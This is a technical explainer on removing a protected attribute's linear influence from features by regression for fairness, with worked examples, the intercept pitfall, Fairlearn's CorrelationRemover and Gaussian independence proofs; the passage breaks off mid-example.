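# Residualising features on a protected attribute with linear regression: when the residuals are uncorrelated with it and when they are independent of it

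## What residualising is for, and the three things "unrelated" can mean

Residualising prepares data before a model is trained on it. It starts from a protected attribute A, a characteristic such as sex, race or age on which decisions should not depend. Every other recorded variable that the model uses, such as income, is a feature X. An analyst fits a linear regression that predicts each feature from A, subtracts the prediction, and gives the model what is left, the residual R. The analyst hopes that the residuals keep what was useful in the features for predicting an outcome Y, such as loan repayment, but are no longer related to A. How far this succeeds depends on which of the three usual meanings of "unrelated" is used, and some are much stronger than others.

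Deleting the column that holds A is simpler than residualising, but it fails because of proxies, features that carry information about the protected attribute. Researchers call this approach fairness through unawareness. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, gives ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as examples of proxies. A first name on a résumé is a proxy for sex by itself, but some features are proxies only in combination. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of browsing history, which can reveal a person's gender.

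Combinations of features are harder to deal with, because each feature looks harmless on its own. In the textbook chapter *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan mention that visits to pinterest.com were once slightly correlated with being female in the United States, but far too weakly to classify anyone by. Many weakly correlated features together can still predict a person's group accurately. Suppose a feature follows a normal distribution in each of two equally large groups, with the same spread and with averages 0.2 standard deviations apart. The best guess of a person's group from that one feature is right 54% of the time. With 100 such features, independent of one another within each group, the best guess is right 84% of the time, and with 400 it is right 98% of the time. (For k features the accuracy is Φ(0.1√k), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.) A model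 that would have used A can therefore estimate it from the other columns and make much the same predictions.

Even a rule with three inputs and no machine learning can disadvantage a group without using the protected attribute. Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch Executive Agency for Education scored more than 350,000 students for the risk that they were receiving a college grant improperly. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes the rule, which used type of education, age, and distance to the parents' address. It did not use migration background, but it still put students with a non-European migration background at a disadvantage, and nobody noticed for over ten years. In 2024 the responsible minister apologised for indirect discrimination and announced EUR 61 million in compensation.

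*Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a chapter from Stanford's MSE 125 course, isolates the mechanism in a simulation of 5,000 artificial people in two groups. The outcome depends mainly on ability to repay and modestly on A, and a proxy (such as ZIP code in a segregated city) depends on both ability and A. With all three variables as inputs, a model's average predicted probabilities differed by 0.105 between the groups. With only the proxy, the gap was 0.147. The comparison is slightly unfair to unawareness because the second model excluded ability as well as A, but it does show that a gap can exist when A is not an input.

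One could delete the proxies too, but many of them are also good predictors. Sharma's example is length of credit history, which a lender has good reason to want but which is also a proxy for age. Residualising is an attempt to keep part of such a feature.

### From a feature to its residual

Imagine a graph with age along the bottom and length of credit history up the side, both in years, and one dot for each person. Older people have had longer to build up a history, so the cloud of dots slopes upwards. Linear regression draws a straight line through the cloud, choosing the one that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances between dots and line as small as possible. Say that the line is

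predicted history = −7 + 0.4 × age.

The line predicts 5 years of history at age 30 and 21 years at age 70. The residual is a dot's height above or below the line. A 30-year-old with 7 years of history has a residual of +2, and a 70-year-old with 18 years has a residual of −3. The older applicant has 11 more years of history but a lower residual, because the residual measures history against what the line predicts for that age. In symbols, R = X − (b₀ + b₁A), where b₀ is the intercept and b₁ is the slope. If A has only two values, the line runs through the two group averages, so a person's residual is their value minus their own group's average.

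Residualising entered fairness research by several routes. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) credits it to work by Berk in 2009, which regressed each predictor in turn on the protected attributes and used the residuals. Lum and Johndrow (2016), in *A statistical framework for fair predictive algorithms*, proposed a broader family of adjustments in which a linear regression with normal errors can serve as the model of a feature. Komiyama and Shimao (2017), in *Two-stage Algorithm for Fairness-aware Machine Learning*, adapted the idea from econometrics, where two-stage least squares regresses one set of variables on another and carries the fitted values forward. Their algorithm carries the residuals forward instead. *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty* (2021) describes a 2018 method that also begins with least-squares residuals, and *Learning Fair and Interpretable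 Representations via Linear Orthogonalization* (2019) belongs to the same line of work. The method is also available in software, notably as the CorrelationRemover in the Python package Fairlearn. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) still uses it, residualising features on an estimate of the protected attribute.

### Uncorrelated, mean-independent, independent

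The weakest of the three conditions is zero correlation. R and A are uncorrelated when their covariance is zero:

Cov(R, A) = E[RA] − E[R]·E[A] = 0,

where E stands for the average over the population. No sloping straight line then predicts R from A any better than a flat one does. A curved relation can survive.

R is mean-independent of A when the average of R is the same at every value of A, that is, when E[R | A = a] = E[R] for every a. Unlike the other conditions, this one depends on the order of the variables, because R can be mean-independent of A while the average of A still varies with R.

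Independence is the strongest. It requires the whole distribution of R to be the same at every value of A:

P(R ≤ r | A = a) = P(R ≤ r) for every r and every a.

*Independence, Covariance and Correlation*, a University of Texas teaching note, gives the intuition that two variables are independent when the distribution of one does not depend on the value of the other. The residual R must therefore have the same average, spread, skew and extremes at every value of the protected attribute A. Knowing R then does not help anyone guess A.

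Independence implies mean-independence, which in turn implies that R and A are uncorrelated, provided the averages involved exist. If R is independent of A, it has the same distribution at every value of A, and therefore the same average. Averaging RA first among people who share a value of A and then across those values gives E[RA] = E[A·E[R | A]]. If R is mean-independent of A, E[R | A] is always the constant E[R], so the right-hand side is E[A]·E[R] and the covariance is zero.

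Neither implication holds in reverse, and *Mean independent and correlated variables*, a short mathematical note, gives a counterexample for each. For the first, let the pair (R, A) take the values (1, 3), (−3, 1), (−1, −3) and (3, −1) with equal probability. Both variables average zero, and the products 3, −3, 3 and −3 cancel, so the covariance is zero. Yet R is always −3 when A is 1 and always 1 when A is 3. Each value of R occurs with only one value of A, so R is a perfect proxy for A even though the two are uncorrelated.

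An example of the second is a random point on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, where A is the point's horizontal position and R is its vertical position. When A is 0, R is either 1 or −1. When A is 0.8, R is either 0.6 or −0.6. The two values are equally likely, so R averages zero at every value of A and is mean-independent of A. But the spread of R shrinks towards the sides of the circle, so R is not independent of A. If R is 0.9, for example, A cannot be 0.8.

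How much the gap between the two weaker conditions matters depends on the protected attribute. With two groups there is no gap. Code A as 0 and 1, let p be the share of people with A = 1, and write m₀ and m₁ for the average of R in the two groups. Then E[RA] = p·m₁ and E[R] = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀, so

Cov(R, A) = p·m₁ − p·[p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀] = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀).

As long as both groups have members, this is zero exactly when the two averages are equal. Two averages always lie on a straight line, so covariance cannot miss a difference between them. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) uses the same identity for a model's predictions: the squared correlation with a two-group attribute is proportional to the squared gap between the group averages. If an attribute has several categories, such as race, and each category has its own 0/1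 column, zero covariance with every column forces every group's average to equal the overall average. With a single column that numbers the categories 1, 2, 3, the covariance can be zero even when the group averages differ. Equal averages don't make the residuals independent of the attribute, because one group's residuals may be far more spread out than another's.

Age is different, because residuals can have zero covariance with it while their average still varies by age. In the credit history example, suppose the population has equal numbers of people aged 30, 50 and 70, with average histories of 4, 15 and 20 years. The least-squares line is the one above, −7 + 0.4 × age, which predicts 5, 13 and 21, so the average residuals are −1, +2 and −1. Their covariance with age is zero because the 30-year-olds and the 70-year-olds cancel out. Yet the 50-year-olds' residuals are on average three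 years higher than everyone else's, and a model could treat middle-aged applicants differently on that basis. Mean-independence requires the average residual to be the same at every age, which zero covariance does not guarantee. Carnegie Mellon University's *uncorrelated vs independent* gives a continuous version, in which X is uniform between −1 and 1 and Y is its absolute value. The covariance is zero although X determines Y completely.

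### Demographic parity, and why independence is the target

These conditions concern the inputs. What people on the receiving end experience is the prediction, written Ŷ, and the fairness criterion that goes with residualising is a condition on it. Demographic parity, or statistical parity, requires Ŷ to be independent of A. For a yes-or-no prediction this means that

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the same for every a,

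so that a lender approves the same share of each group. COMPAS, a risk score that judges in Broward County, Florida, used when setting bail, does not satisfy it. By the count in the Stanford MSE 125 chapter, the score put 57.6% of Black defendants and 33.1% of White defendants at medium or high risk.

When the prediction is a number, some authors, such as Yeom and colleagues, require only that the average prediction be the same in both groups. Here the term keeps its full meaning, and the difference matters when someone applies a cut-off. *Classification* points out that if a score is independent of A, then so is any decision that compares it with one common threshold. Equal averages do not guarantee this. If two groups have normally distributed scores with an average of 50, but the standard deviation is 5 in the first and 15 in the second, accepting everyone above 65 admits about 0.1% of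 the first group and about 16% of the second.

Adjusting the features can satisfy a criterion about predictions because, if the whole set of features is independent of A, so is every prediction computed from those features alone. For any model, the people approved are those whose features fall in some region of the space of possible feature values. If the features have the same distribution in every group, the same share of every group falls in that region. This holds for a weighted sum or a neural network, even if the outcomes in the training data differ sharply between groups. Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025) state this as a lemma in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* and build their method on it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan derive it from the data processing inequality, the theorem in information theory that no computation on a set of data can add information about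 A.

In the wording of the fact, "alone" excludes a model that also takes A or an unadjusted feature. "The whole set" is easier to overlook, and means that the features must be jointly independent of A. For example, let A be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let R₁ be a fair coin toss, also +1 or −1, that is independent of A, and let R₂ = A × R₁. R₁ and R₂ are each independent of A, because each is equally likely to be +1 or −1 in both groups, but together they determine A, since R₁ × R₂ = A. Lum and Johndrow warn that adjusting features one at a time does not guarantee fair predictions for this reason, though it may be adequate with some models and some data. Bearth and colleagues acknowledge the problem and accept it in their own application, because the joint distributions that a full adjustment needs are very hard to estimate.

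Zero correlation gives a narrower guarantee. If features are uncorrelated with A, so is any weighted sum of them, because Cov(w₁R₁ + w₂R₂, A) = w₁·Cov(R₁, A) + w₂·Cov(R₂, A). Mean-independence passes to weighted sums in the same way. Neither property necessarily passes to squares, products or thresholds. Every weighted sum of the two coins above is uncorrelated with A, but a model that multiplies them recovers A exactly.

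## Computing the residuals, and why the regression needs an intercept

To residualise a dataset, an analyst codes the protected attribute as one or more numeric columns, regresses each feature on those columns with an intercept, keeps the residuals and drops the attribute. The easiest mistake is to leave out the intercept, which can make the residuals differ between groups by more than the original features did.

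The regression needs the protected attribute in numeric form. A numeric attribute, such as age, can go in as it is. An attribute with two categories needs one column, with 0 for one group and 1 for the other. An attribute with k categories needs k − 1 indicator columns, each holding 1 for the people in one category and 0 for everyone else. People in the remaining category, called the reference category, have 0 in every column. Any category can be the reference, because a regression with an intercept predicts each category's average value of the feature whichever one is chosen. A kth column would duplicate the intercept, since the k columns sum to 1 for every person, and the regression would no longer have a unique set of coefficients.

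A single column numbered 1, 2, 3 would treat the categories as evenly spaced points on a scale. If three equally large categories average 10, 16 and 10 on some feature, the best straight line through those averages is flat, at 12. Subtracting 12 from every value leaves the middle category's average 6 above the other two, as before.

Each feature then gets its own regression on the same columns. These regressions don't use the outcome Y, so the residuals are the same whichever outcome the model later predicts.

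Dropping A at the end is essential. Since X = R + b₀ + b₁A, anyone who has both R and A can rebuild X, and a linear regression on R and A makes the same predictions as one on X and A. In *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2023) prove more generally that the residuals and A together carry all the information about an outcome that the original features and A did. This is useful to them because they measure how much a feature matters for an outcome by removing its traces from the other features and then checking how much prediction improves when they add it back. For fairness, it means that residualising achieves nothing if the model has access to A.

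### What least squares guarantees

For the n people in the training data, the quantity that the regression minimises is

Σ(Xᵢ − b₀ − b₁Aᵢ)².

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each coefficient is zero. The derivative with respect to b₀ is −2ΣRᵢ, and the derivative with respect to b₁ is −2ΣAᵢRᵢ. Setting them to zero gives the two normal equations:

ΣRᵢ = 0 (from the intercept)

ΣAᵢRᵢ = 0 (from the slope).

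The intercept equation means that the residuals average zero. The slope equation looks as if it means zero covariance, but it is not enough by itself. The covariance in the data is

Cov(A, R) = mean(AR) − mean(A)·mean(R).

The covariance of A and R is mean(AR) − mean(A)mean(R). The slope equation makes the first term zero, and the intercept equation makes the second term zero by setting mean(R) to zero. A regression without an intercept lacks that second equation, so its residuals can still be correlated with A.

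Solving the two equations gives b₁ = Cov(A, X)/Var(A) and b₀ = mean(X) − b₁·mean(A). In the credit history example, the covariance between age and history is 106.7 and the variance of age is 266.7, so the slope is 0.4. The average history is 13 years and the average age is 50, so the intercept is 13 − 0.4 × 50 = −7.

Least squares with an intercept makes the covariance between R and A zero in the training data. This follows from arithmetic, so it holds even if the relation between X and A is not a straight line, the spread is unequal or the variables are not normally distributed. Assumptions such as joint Gaussianity are needed only to conclude that R is independent of A.

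Janssen and colleagues' Theorem E.3 states that the residuals of a simple linear regression have zero covariance with the predictor. The proof starts from the same covariance formula and drops the term mean(A)·mean(R) on the ground that the residuals average zero. It then uses the matrix formula for least squares to show that the remaining term is also zero. The matrix step holds for any least-squares fit, with or without an intercept, but dropping the other term is valid only if the fit has an intercept or something equivalent. The paper meets this condition, because the residual formula after the proof includes an intercept, and Theorem C.1, which omits one, has the variables centred first. Someone who copied only the matrix formula into their own code could easily miss this requirement.

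### Four people, with and without an intercept

A small example shows how much difference the intercept makes. Group 0 has two people, with values 40 and 60 on some feature, and group 1 has two people, with values 50 and 70. The group means are 50 and 60, a gap of 10.

With an intercept, the regression predicts 50 for group 0 and 60 for group 1. The residuals are −10 and 10 in both groups, so the groups' mean residuals no longer differ.

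Without an intercept, the line has to pass through the origin, so it predicts 0 for everyone in group 0. The slope is ΣAᵢXᵢ/ΣAᵢ² = (50 + 70)/2 = 60. Group 1's residuals are −10 and 10, while group 0's are its original values, 40 and 60. Group 1's mean was 10 above group 0's and is now 50 below it. A model could now separate the two groups with a single threshold, which was not possible with the original values because they overlapped.

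The normal equations show how this happens. A fit without an intercept guarantees only that ΣAᵢRᵢ = 0, so mean(AR) is zero and

Cov(A, R) = −mean(A)·mean(R).

Here mean(A) is 0.5 and mean(R) is 25, so the covariance is −12.5. Before the adjustment it was +2.5.

Without an intercept, the gap between the groups' average residuals changes when a constant is added to every value or when the group labels are swapped, though neither should matter. The regression leaves group 0's values unchanged and gives group 1 an average residual of zero, so the new gap is group 0's average with its sign reversed. Adding 1,000 to everyone's value, as a change of scale might, would change the gap from −50 to −1,050. If the labels are swapped, so that the people with 40 and 60 are coded 1 and the others 0, the slope is 50, the residuals are −10, 10, 50 and 70, and the others' average lead grows from 10 to 60.

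The formula gives a covariance of zero if either A or R averages zero. An analyst can make A average zero by centring it, which turns the codes into −0.5 and 0.5. The slope is then 10, as it was with an intercept, and the residuals are 45, 65, 45 and 65. These are the residuals from the intercept fit plus 55, the overall average of the feature. Because the 55 is the same for everyone, it carries no information about group membership.

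Centring only X leaves part of the gap between the groups. The four values become −15, 5, −5 and 15, the slope through the origin is 5, and the residuals are −15, 5, −10 and 10, so half of the original gap remains. With any two groups, the share of the gap that remains equals the share of people coded 1. If one group makes up 10% of the data, coding it as 1 removes 90% of the gap, while coding it as 0 removes only 10%.

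| Fit | Group 0 | Group 1 | Group 1's average minus group 0's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 40, 60 | 50, 70 | 10 |
| With an intercept | −10, 10 | −10, 10 | 0 |
| No intercept | 40, 60 | −10, 10 | −50 |
| No intercept, A centred | 45, 65 | 45, 65 | 0 |
| No intercept, only X centred | −15, 5 | −10, 10 | 5 |

The same problem occurs with a numerical attribute, though the effect can be smaller. In the credit history example, a line through the origin has a slope of 0.27 instead of 0.4, and 32% of the covariance with age remains in the residuals.

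### Formulas in print that leave the constant out

The two-stage algorithm of Komiyama and Shimao computes its residuals as

U = X − S(SᵀS)⁻¹SᵀX,

where S holds the protected attributes, with one row per person. This is the formula for a regression on the columns of S and nothing else, and the paper does not put a column of ones into S. Its experiments on real data do use a constant, but in the second stage, where the algorithm predicts the outcome. A constant there moves every prediction by the same amount, so it cannot close a gap between groups that the residuals have brought with them.

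The omission matters for their Theorem 2, which is meant to show that the covariance between the residuals and the attribute shrinks to zero as the training data grow, under very mild assumptions about the distribution. The proof assumes that (SᵀS)⁻¹SᵀX converges to Cov(S, S)⁻¹Cov(S, X). But SᵀS and SᵀX are sums of products without the means subtracted, so for a single attribute A the coefficient converges to E[AX]/E[A²]. The two limits agree if A has mean zero, but generally differ otherwise. If the four people above are the whole population, the limit in the proof is 2.5/0.25 = 10 and the actual limit is 30/0.5 = 60. The theorem holds if the attribute is centred or S includes a constant column.

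The missing intercept doesn't affect their Theorem 1, which assumes that each feature is a multiple of the attribute plus noise with mean zero. Under that assumption, people with A = 0 average zero on every feature, so the regression line should pass through the origin. Raw features such as income or years of schooling rarely meet this assumption. Their simulations are also unaffected, because they draw the attribute from a normal distribution with mean zero. Although the printed formula has no intercept, the code for the experiments on real data may have included one or centred the attribute, in which case those results stand.

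The description of InformationFilter, a fairness tool in another Python package, scikit-lego, has the same gap. *Source code for sklego.preprocessing.projections* gives a version of the Gram–Schmidt process, which subtracts from each column its projection onto the sensitive columns, but the formula uses the raw columns without centring them. Anyone who follows the formula should centre the sensitive columns first.

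Code that omits the intercept is still correct if S contains all k indicator columns of a categorical attribute, because those columns sum to a column of ones. The fit then predicts each category's average, just as it would with k − 1 of the columns and an intercept.

### Several protected attributes at once

If the aim is to remove both sex and age, all their columns should go into one regression. The regression then has one slope equation for each column, and these equations, together with the intercept equation, make the residuals' covariance with every column zero.

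Removing the attributes one after the other does not achieve this if they are correlated. Suppose there are four women and four men, three of the women and one of the men are over 50, and a feature is 10 higher for women and 10 higher for people over 50. Women average 17.5 and men 2.5. Regressing the feature on sex and keeping the residuals closes that gap. Regressing those residuals on age group closes the age gap but reopens the sex gap, leaving women 3.75 below men. This happens because age group is correlated with sex, so subtracting a multiple of it from residuals that are uncorrelated with sex makes the result correlated with sex again. A single regression on both columns estimates both effects as 10 and leaves no gap by sex or age group.

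Even a joint regression equalises averages only for the columns it contains. With one column for sex and one for a two-category race variable, women and men have the same average residual, and so do the two races, but the four combinations of sex and race can still differ. Suppose the combinations are equally large, and the feature averages 10 for women of one race and men of the other, and 0 for the remaining two combinations. Women and men then both average 5, as do the two races. Both slopes are therefore zero, and the differences of 10 between combinations remain in the residuals. To remove them, the analyst has to treat each combination as its own category. With two sexes and six racial categories, that means 12 categories and 11 indicator columns, some of which may cover very few people.

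Komiyama and Shimao tried residualising on sex and age together in the Adult dataset, where a model predicts whether a person in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000. They measured the ratio between the two sexes' rates of positive predictions, lower over higher. The ratio was 0.30 with ordinary least squares, 0.83 after residualising on sex alone, and only 0.65 after residualising on both sex and age. Adding age cannot weaken the zero covariance between the residuals and sex, but that guarantee doesn't extend to yes-or-no predictions like these. The runs may also have differed because the researchers equalised the variance of the residuals between groups for two-group attributes, and they don't describe an equivalent step for sex and age together.

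### Fairlearn's CorrelationRemover

The best-documented implementation, the CorrelationRemover, centres the attribute instead of fitting an intercept. In the documentation as it stood in December 2026, Fairlearn writes the problem for each feature column z as finding the weights w that minimise

‖z − (S − S̄)w‖²,

where S holds the sensitive columns, S̄ holds their means, and the double bars with the square stand for the sum of squares. The tool replaces z by z − (S − S̄)w and drops the sensitive columns. On the four people above, the formula gives 45, 65, 45 and 65. Since it does not centre the features, they keep their original averages, and a column of incomes still looks roughly like a column of incomes.

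Fairlearn describes the method as retaining as much information as possible, measured by least-squares error. This is true in a precise sense. Write R for the adjusted column, and let V be any other column that has zero covariance with A. The difference X − V is the sum of X − R, which is a multiple of the centred attribute, and R − V, which has zero covariance with the attribute. The products of those two parts therefore add up to zero, and

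Σ(X − V)² = Σ(X − R)² + Σ(R − V)².

The left-hand side is smallest when V = R, so no other column that is uncorrelated with A lies closer to the original feature. The calculation doesn't involve Y, so R may not be the most useful such column for predicting Y.

With several sensitive columns, the tool should centre each one on its own mean, as its documentation describes. Using a single mean taken over all the columns would bring back the problem of the missing intercept. Suppose three categories make up 50%, 40% and 10% of the data and average 50, 60 and 40 on a feature. The indicator columns for the 40% and 10% categories have means of 0.4 and 0.1, and their shared mean would be 0.25. Centring both columns on 0.25 would give adjusted averages of 39, 24 and 98, so the smallest category would move from slightly below the others to far above them. With separate means, all three adjusted averages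 are 53.

Fairlearn's recent release notes mention no change to the centring. The *v0.12.0* notes list a correction to the tool's formula in the documentation, a fixed constructor and new input validation. The *v0.13.0* notes list support for more kinds of data table, and the *v0.14.0* notes, for the June 2026 release, do not mention the tool. Because the documentation may not match the code, anyone with several sensitive columns should test the output directly. With full removal, the covariance between every adjusted feature and every sensitive column should be zero in the training data, up to rounding.

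The worked example in Fairlearn's *Preprocessing* guide shows why the coding matters. It uses hospital records of patients with diabetes and removes the correlation between an indicator for African American patients and three features: time in hospital, earlier inpatient days and Medicare coverage. Afterwards, the correlations with that indicator round to zero. The data have six racial categories, including "Other" and "Unknown", but the example deletes the other five indicators before the fit. The adjustment therefore matches the average for African American patients to the average for everyone else. Any differences between other groups, such as Asian and Hispanic patients, remain. Removing those too would take five indicator columns.

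### Removing only part of the correlation

The CorrelationRemover has a setting called alpha, between 0 and 1, for partial removal. The output is

alpha × (adjusted feature) + (1 − alpha) × (original feature).

The default is 1, which removes everything. The adjusted feature has zero covariance with A, so

Cov(output, A) = (1 − alpha)·Cov(X, A).

With two groups, the gap between the group averages shrinks in the same proportion. At alpha = 0.5, the four people get 42.5, 62.5, 47.5 and 67.5, and the gap falls from 10 to 5.

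The correlation falls proportionally less than the covariance, because the adjustment also reduces the feature's spread, and correlation is measured relative to spread. In the four-person example, setting alpha to 0.5 lowers the correlation from 0.45 to 0.24. The difference is much larger for a strong proxy. If a feature has a correlation of 0.9 with A, the same alpha leaves a correlation of 0.72. An analyst who reads alpha as the share of correlation removed will therefore overestimate its effect on strong proxies, which are the features that matter most.

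Partial removal also works poorly when there are many features. With 400 features whose group averages lie 0.2 standard deviations apart, the best guess of a person's group is right 98% of the time. Halving every gap lowers the accuracy only to 84%.

Skipping features that look only weakly related to A also leaves some correlation in the data. In their own implementation, Janssen and colleagues subtract the fitted line only if its slope is statistically significant at the 1% level. With 1,000 people, a feature can have a correlation of about 0.08 with A and still be left unadjusted. That may do little harm when the aim is to rank features by importance. But in a fairness application, 100 features just under the threshold, independent of one another within two equally large groups, would be enough to guess a person's group correctly 79% of the time. It is therefore better to residualise every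 feature.

### Using the coefficients on new people

The covariance is exactly zero in the data used to fit the coefficients, but most of the people the model will be applied to are not in those data. For a new applicant, the lender takes b₀ and b₁ from the training data and computes X − b₀ − b₁A, which requires knowing the applicant's A. Komiyama and Shimao's algorithm also learns the coefficients on training data and applies them unchanged to test data. Fairlearn likewise separates a "fit" step from a "transform" step.

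Refitting the regression on each new batch of applicants would restore the exact zero, but the model learned its weights from residuals around the old line. A person's residual would also depend on who else applied that week, and a lone applicant would always get a residual of zero.

With frozen coefficients, the covariance among new people is

Cov(A, R) = (β₁ − b₁)·Var(A),

where β₁ is the slope that the regression would have in the whole population and b₁ is the slope in the training data. For two groups the slope is the gap between the averages, so the gap left among new people is the true gap minus the gap in the training data. If the feature has a standard deviation of σ within each group, and the training data contain n₀ and n₁ people from the two groups, the typical size of this error (its standard error) is

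σ·√(1/n₀ + 1/n₁).

The smaller group contributes most of the sum. Take σ = 10 and 1,000 people in the training data. If the groups have 500 members each, the typical error is 0.6. If they have 950 and 50, it is 1.5, and about one in twenty such training sets will give an error of more than 2.8. If they have 980 and 20, the typical error is 2.3. Adding people to the larger group hardly helps, since with 99,950 people in that group and 50 in the smaller one, the typical error is still 1.4.

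An overall correlation can hide this. With groups of 95% and 5%, a leftover gap of 1.45 gives a correlation of only 0.03, which most people would accept, even though the small group's average is 0.145 standard deviations from everyone else's. When one group is small, the gap between averages is a better check than the correlation.

Komiyama and Shimao expect errors of this kind to shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so halving them takes four times as many people. In their data on 1,994 American communities, with median income as the protected attribute and crime rates as the outcome, residualising cut the correlation between predictions and income from 0.50 to 0.04. A remaining correlation of about 0.04 is what one would expect from sampling error in a dataset of that size.

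A linear model takes a weighted sum of the residuals, which is the residual of the same weighted sum of features. For a given set of weights, the formula above therefore applies to the sum, with σ as its spread within each group. The average prediction for a group of 50 will typically be off by about 0.14 of that spread, whether the model uses one feature or a hundred.

If a category has only one member in the training data, the regression predicts that person's value exactly, and the residual is zero on every feature. The next person from the category then has their residual measured from the first person's value, which may be far from the category's average. Splitting people by combinations of attributes soon produces very small categories. Two sexes, six racial categories and five age bands make 60 combinations, which in a dataset of 1,000 averages about 17 people each, with far fewer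 in the rare ones. A category missing from the training data is a worse problem. It has no column, so software that codes unknown categories as all zeros will treat its members as belonging to the reference category, without warning.

More training data reduces sampling error, but it doesn't correct for changes in the gap between groups after training. If the true gap in a feature's mean grows from 10 to 14, the frozen coefficients still subtract 10, so new applicants' residuals differ by 4 on average between groups, even if the original estimate was exact.

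## When the residuals are independent of the attribute

Least squares with an intercept makes the residuals uncorrelated with A in any training data. Whether they are also independent of A depends on the joint distribution of A and the features in the population. The best-known sufficient condition is that A and all the features are jointly Gaussian. The exact condition is broader. This matters in practice because attributes with a few categories, such as sex and race, cannot be jointly Gaussian with the features.

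The proofs below use the coefficients that a regression on the whole population would give. Coefficients estimated from a finite training set differ slightly from these, so the residuals of people outside that set are slightly correlated with the attribute.

### The proof for jointly Gaussian variables

Variables are jointly Gaussian if every weighted sum of them is normally distributed, counting a constant as a normal variable with zero variance. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Multivariate Normal Distributions (ctd.); Characteristic Functions* (2018) proves that variables are jointly Gaussian exactly when each is a constant plus a weighted sum of the same independent standard normal variables, with weights that can differ between variables.

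Suppose A and the features X₁, …, Xₖ are jointly Gaussian. Let αⱼ and βⱼ be the intercept and slope from regressing Xⱼ on A, so the residual is Rⱼ = Xⱼ − αⱼ − βⱼA. The proof has three steps.

Step 1 is to show that A and the residuals are jointly Gaussian too. Any weighted sum of them is also a weighted sum of A and the original features, apart from a constant. For example,

2R₁ + 3R₂ + A = 2X₁ + 3X₂ + (1 − 2β₁ − 3β₂)A − (2α₁ + 3α₂).

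The right-hand side is normal by assumption, so the left-hand side is normal as well. The same rearrangement works for any other weights.

Step 2 is the familiar property of least squares with an intercept: Cov(Rⱼ, A) = 0 for every feature.

Step 3 is to show that zero covariance makes the joint density factorise. Take a single residual with mean 0 and standard deviation σ_R, and let A have mean μ and standard deviation σ_A. If their correlation is ρ, the joint Gaussian density at R = r and A = a is proportional to

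exp{ −[ r²/σ_R² − 2ρ·r(a − μ)/(σ_R·σ_A) + (a − μ)²/σ_A² ] / (2(1 − ρ²)) }.

Only the middle term mixes r with a. When ρ is zero that term disappears, and the expression becomes

exp(−r²/(2σ_R²)) × exp(−(a − μ)²/(2σ_A²)).

The first factor depends only on r and the second only on a. The distribution of R is therefore the same at every value of A, which means that R and A are independent.

With k residuals, r²/σ_R² becomes rᵀΣ⁻¹r, where r is now the vector of residuals and Σ is their covariance matrix. The terms that mix residuals with A disappear as before, so the whole vector is independent of A, though the residuals may still be correlated with one another. A related theorem in StatProofBook, an online collection of proofs, has the stronger conclusion that all the entries of a Gaussian vector are independent of one another exactly when every covariance between them is zero. Residualising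 only requires the covariances between A and the residuals to be zero. A formula sheet from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the version for several attributes. If X and A are both vectors, then X − μ_X − Σ_XA·Σ_AA⁻¹(A − μ_A) is independent of A, where Σ_XA holds the covariances between features and attributes and Σ_AA holds those among the attributes.

The argument from densities fails if some features are redundant, such as the same income in dollars and in euros, because the variables then have no joint density. Almost Sure's *Independence of Normals* (2021) avoids this problem by using characteristic functions, the averages E[exp(i(sR + tA))], which completely determine a distribution. For a jointly Gaussian pair, this average equals the product of the separate averages for R and A, times exp(−st·Cov(R, A)). If the covariance is zero, the extra factor is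 1 for all s and t, so the average equals the product, which happens only when R and A are independent.

Checking that each feature separately is jointly Gaussian with A does not guarantee that the whole vector of residuals is independent of A. All the features and A have to be jointly Gaussian together. Two fair coins can each be independent of A and still determine it together, and two normal variables can determine A's sign in a similar way. Almost Sure constructs three standard normal variables by drawing three sizes independently, tossing a coin for the sign of each of the first two, and giving the third the product of those signs. Any two of the variables are independent and jointly Gaussian, but the product of all three is always positive. Let one be A and the other two be features. Both regression slopes are zero, so the residuals equal the features, and each is independent of A.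 Yet the product of the residuals always has the same sign as A, so a model that multiplies them can tell whether a person's value of A is above or below the average.

### What happens to the information about the outcome

Independence by itself is easy to achieve, since replacing every feature with the number 7 would do it. Janssen and colleagues therefore define an "optimal" preprocessing by three conditions. In the terms used here, they are:

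1. The new features are a deterministic function of the original features and A.
2. The new features, taken together, are independent of A.
3. The new features and A together carry as much information about the outcome Y as the original features and A did.

Replacing every feature with a constant meets conditions 1 and 2 but generally fails condition 3. Leaving the features unchanged meets conditions 1 and 3 but fails condition 2 if any feature is related to A. Condition 1 rules out using data from elsewhere or adding random noise.

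"Information" here means mutual information, I(Y; X), which measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent, and it is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms.

If all the variables are jointly Gaussian, an optimal preprocessing exists (Theorem C.1), and the theorem's proof shows that the residuals R are one. Condition 1 holds by construction, and condition 2 is the result proved above. Condition 3 holds because the features X can be recovered from R and A by adding back what the regression subtracted. No calculation on a set of data can add information about Y, so computing R from X and A gives I(Y; R, A) ≤ I(Y; X, A). Recovering X from R and A gives the opposite inequality, so the two are equal.

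Condition 3 does not require Gaussianity, because the calculation can be reversed for any distribution. Condition 1 does not require it either. If residuals are not optimal in this sense, it is always because they still depend on A.

The word "optimal" can mislead in a fairness application, where the lender drops A before training the model. What the model then has is I(Y; R), and the chain rule of information theory gives

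I(Y; R, A) = I(Y; R) + I(Y; A | R),

where the last term is what A adds for someone who already knows the residuals. This is the information that the lender gives up by not using A. It is also, under ideal conditions, the importance score that Janssen and colleagues would assign to A.

### Age and credit history with numbers

Take a population in which age has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, and length of credit history has a mean of 15 years and a standard deviation of 5. Suppose the two are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.6. The slope is 0.6 × 5/10 = 0.3 and the intercept is 15 − 0.3 × 40 = 3, so

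R = history − 3 − 0.3 × age.
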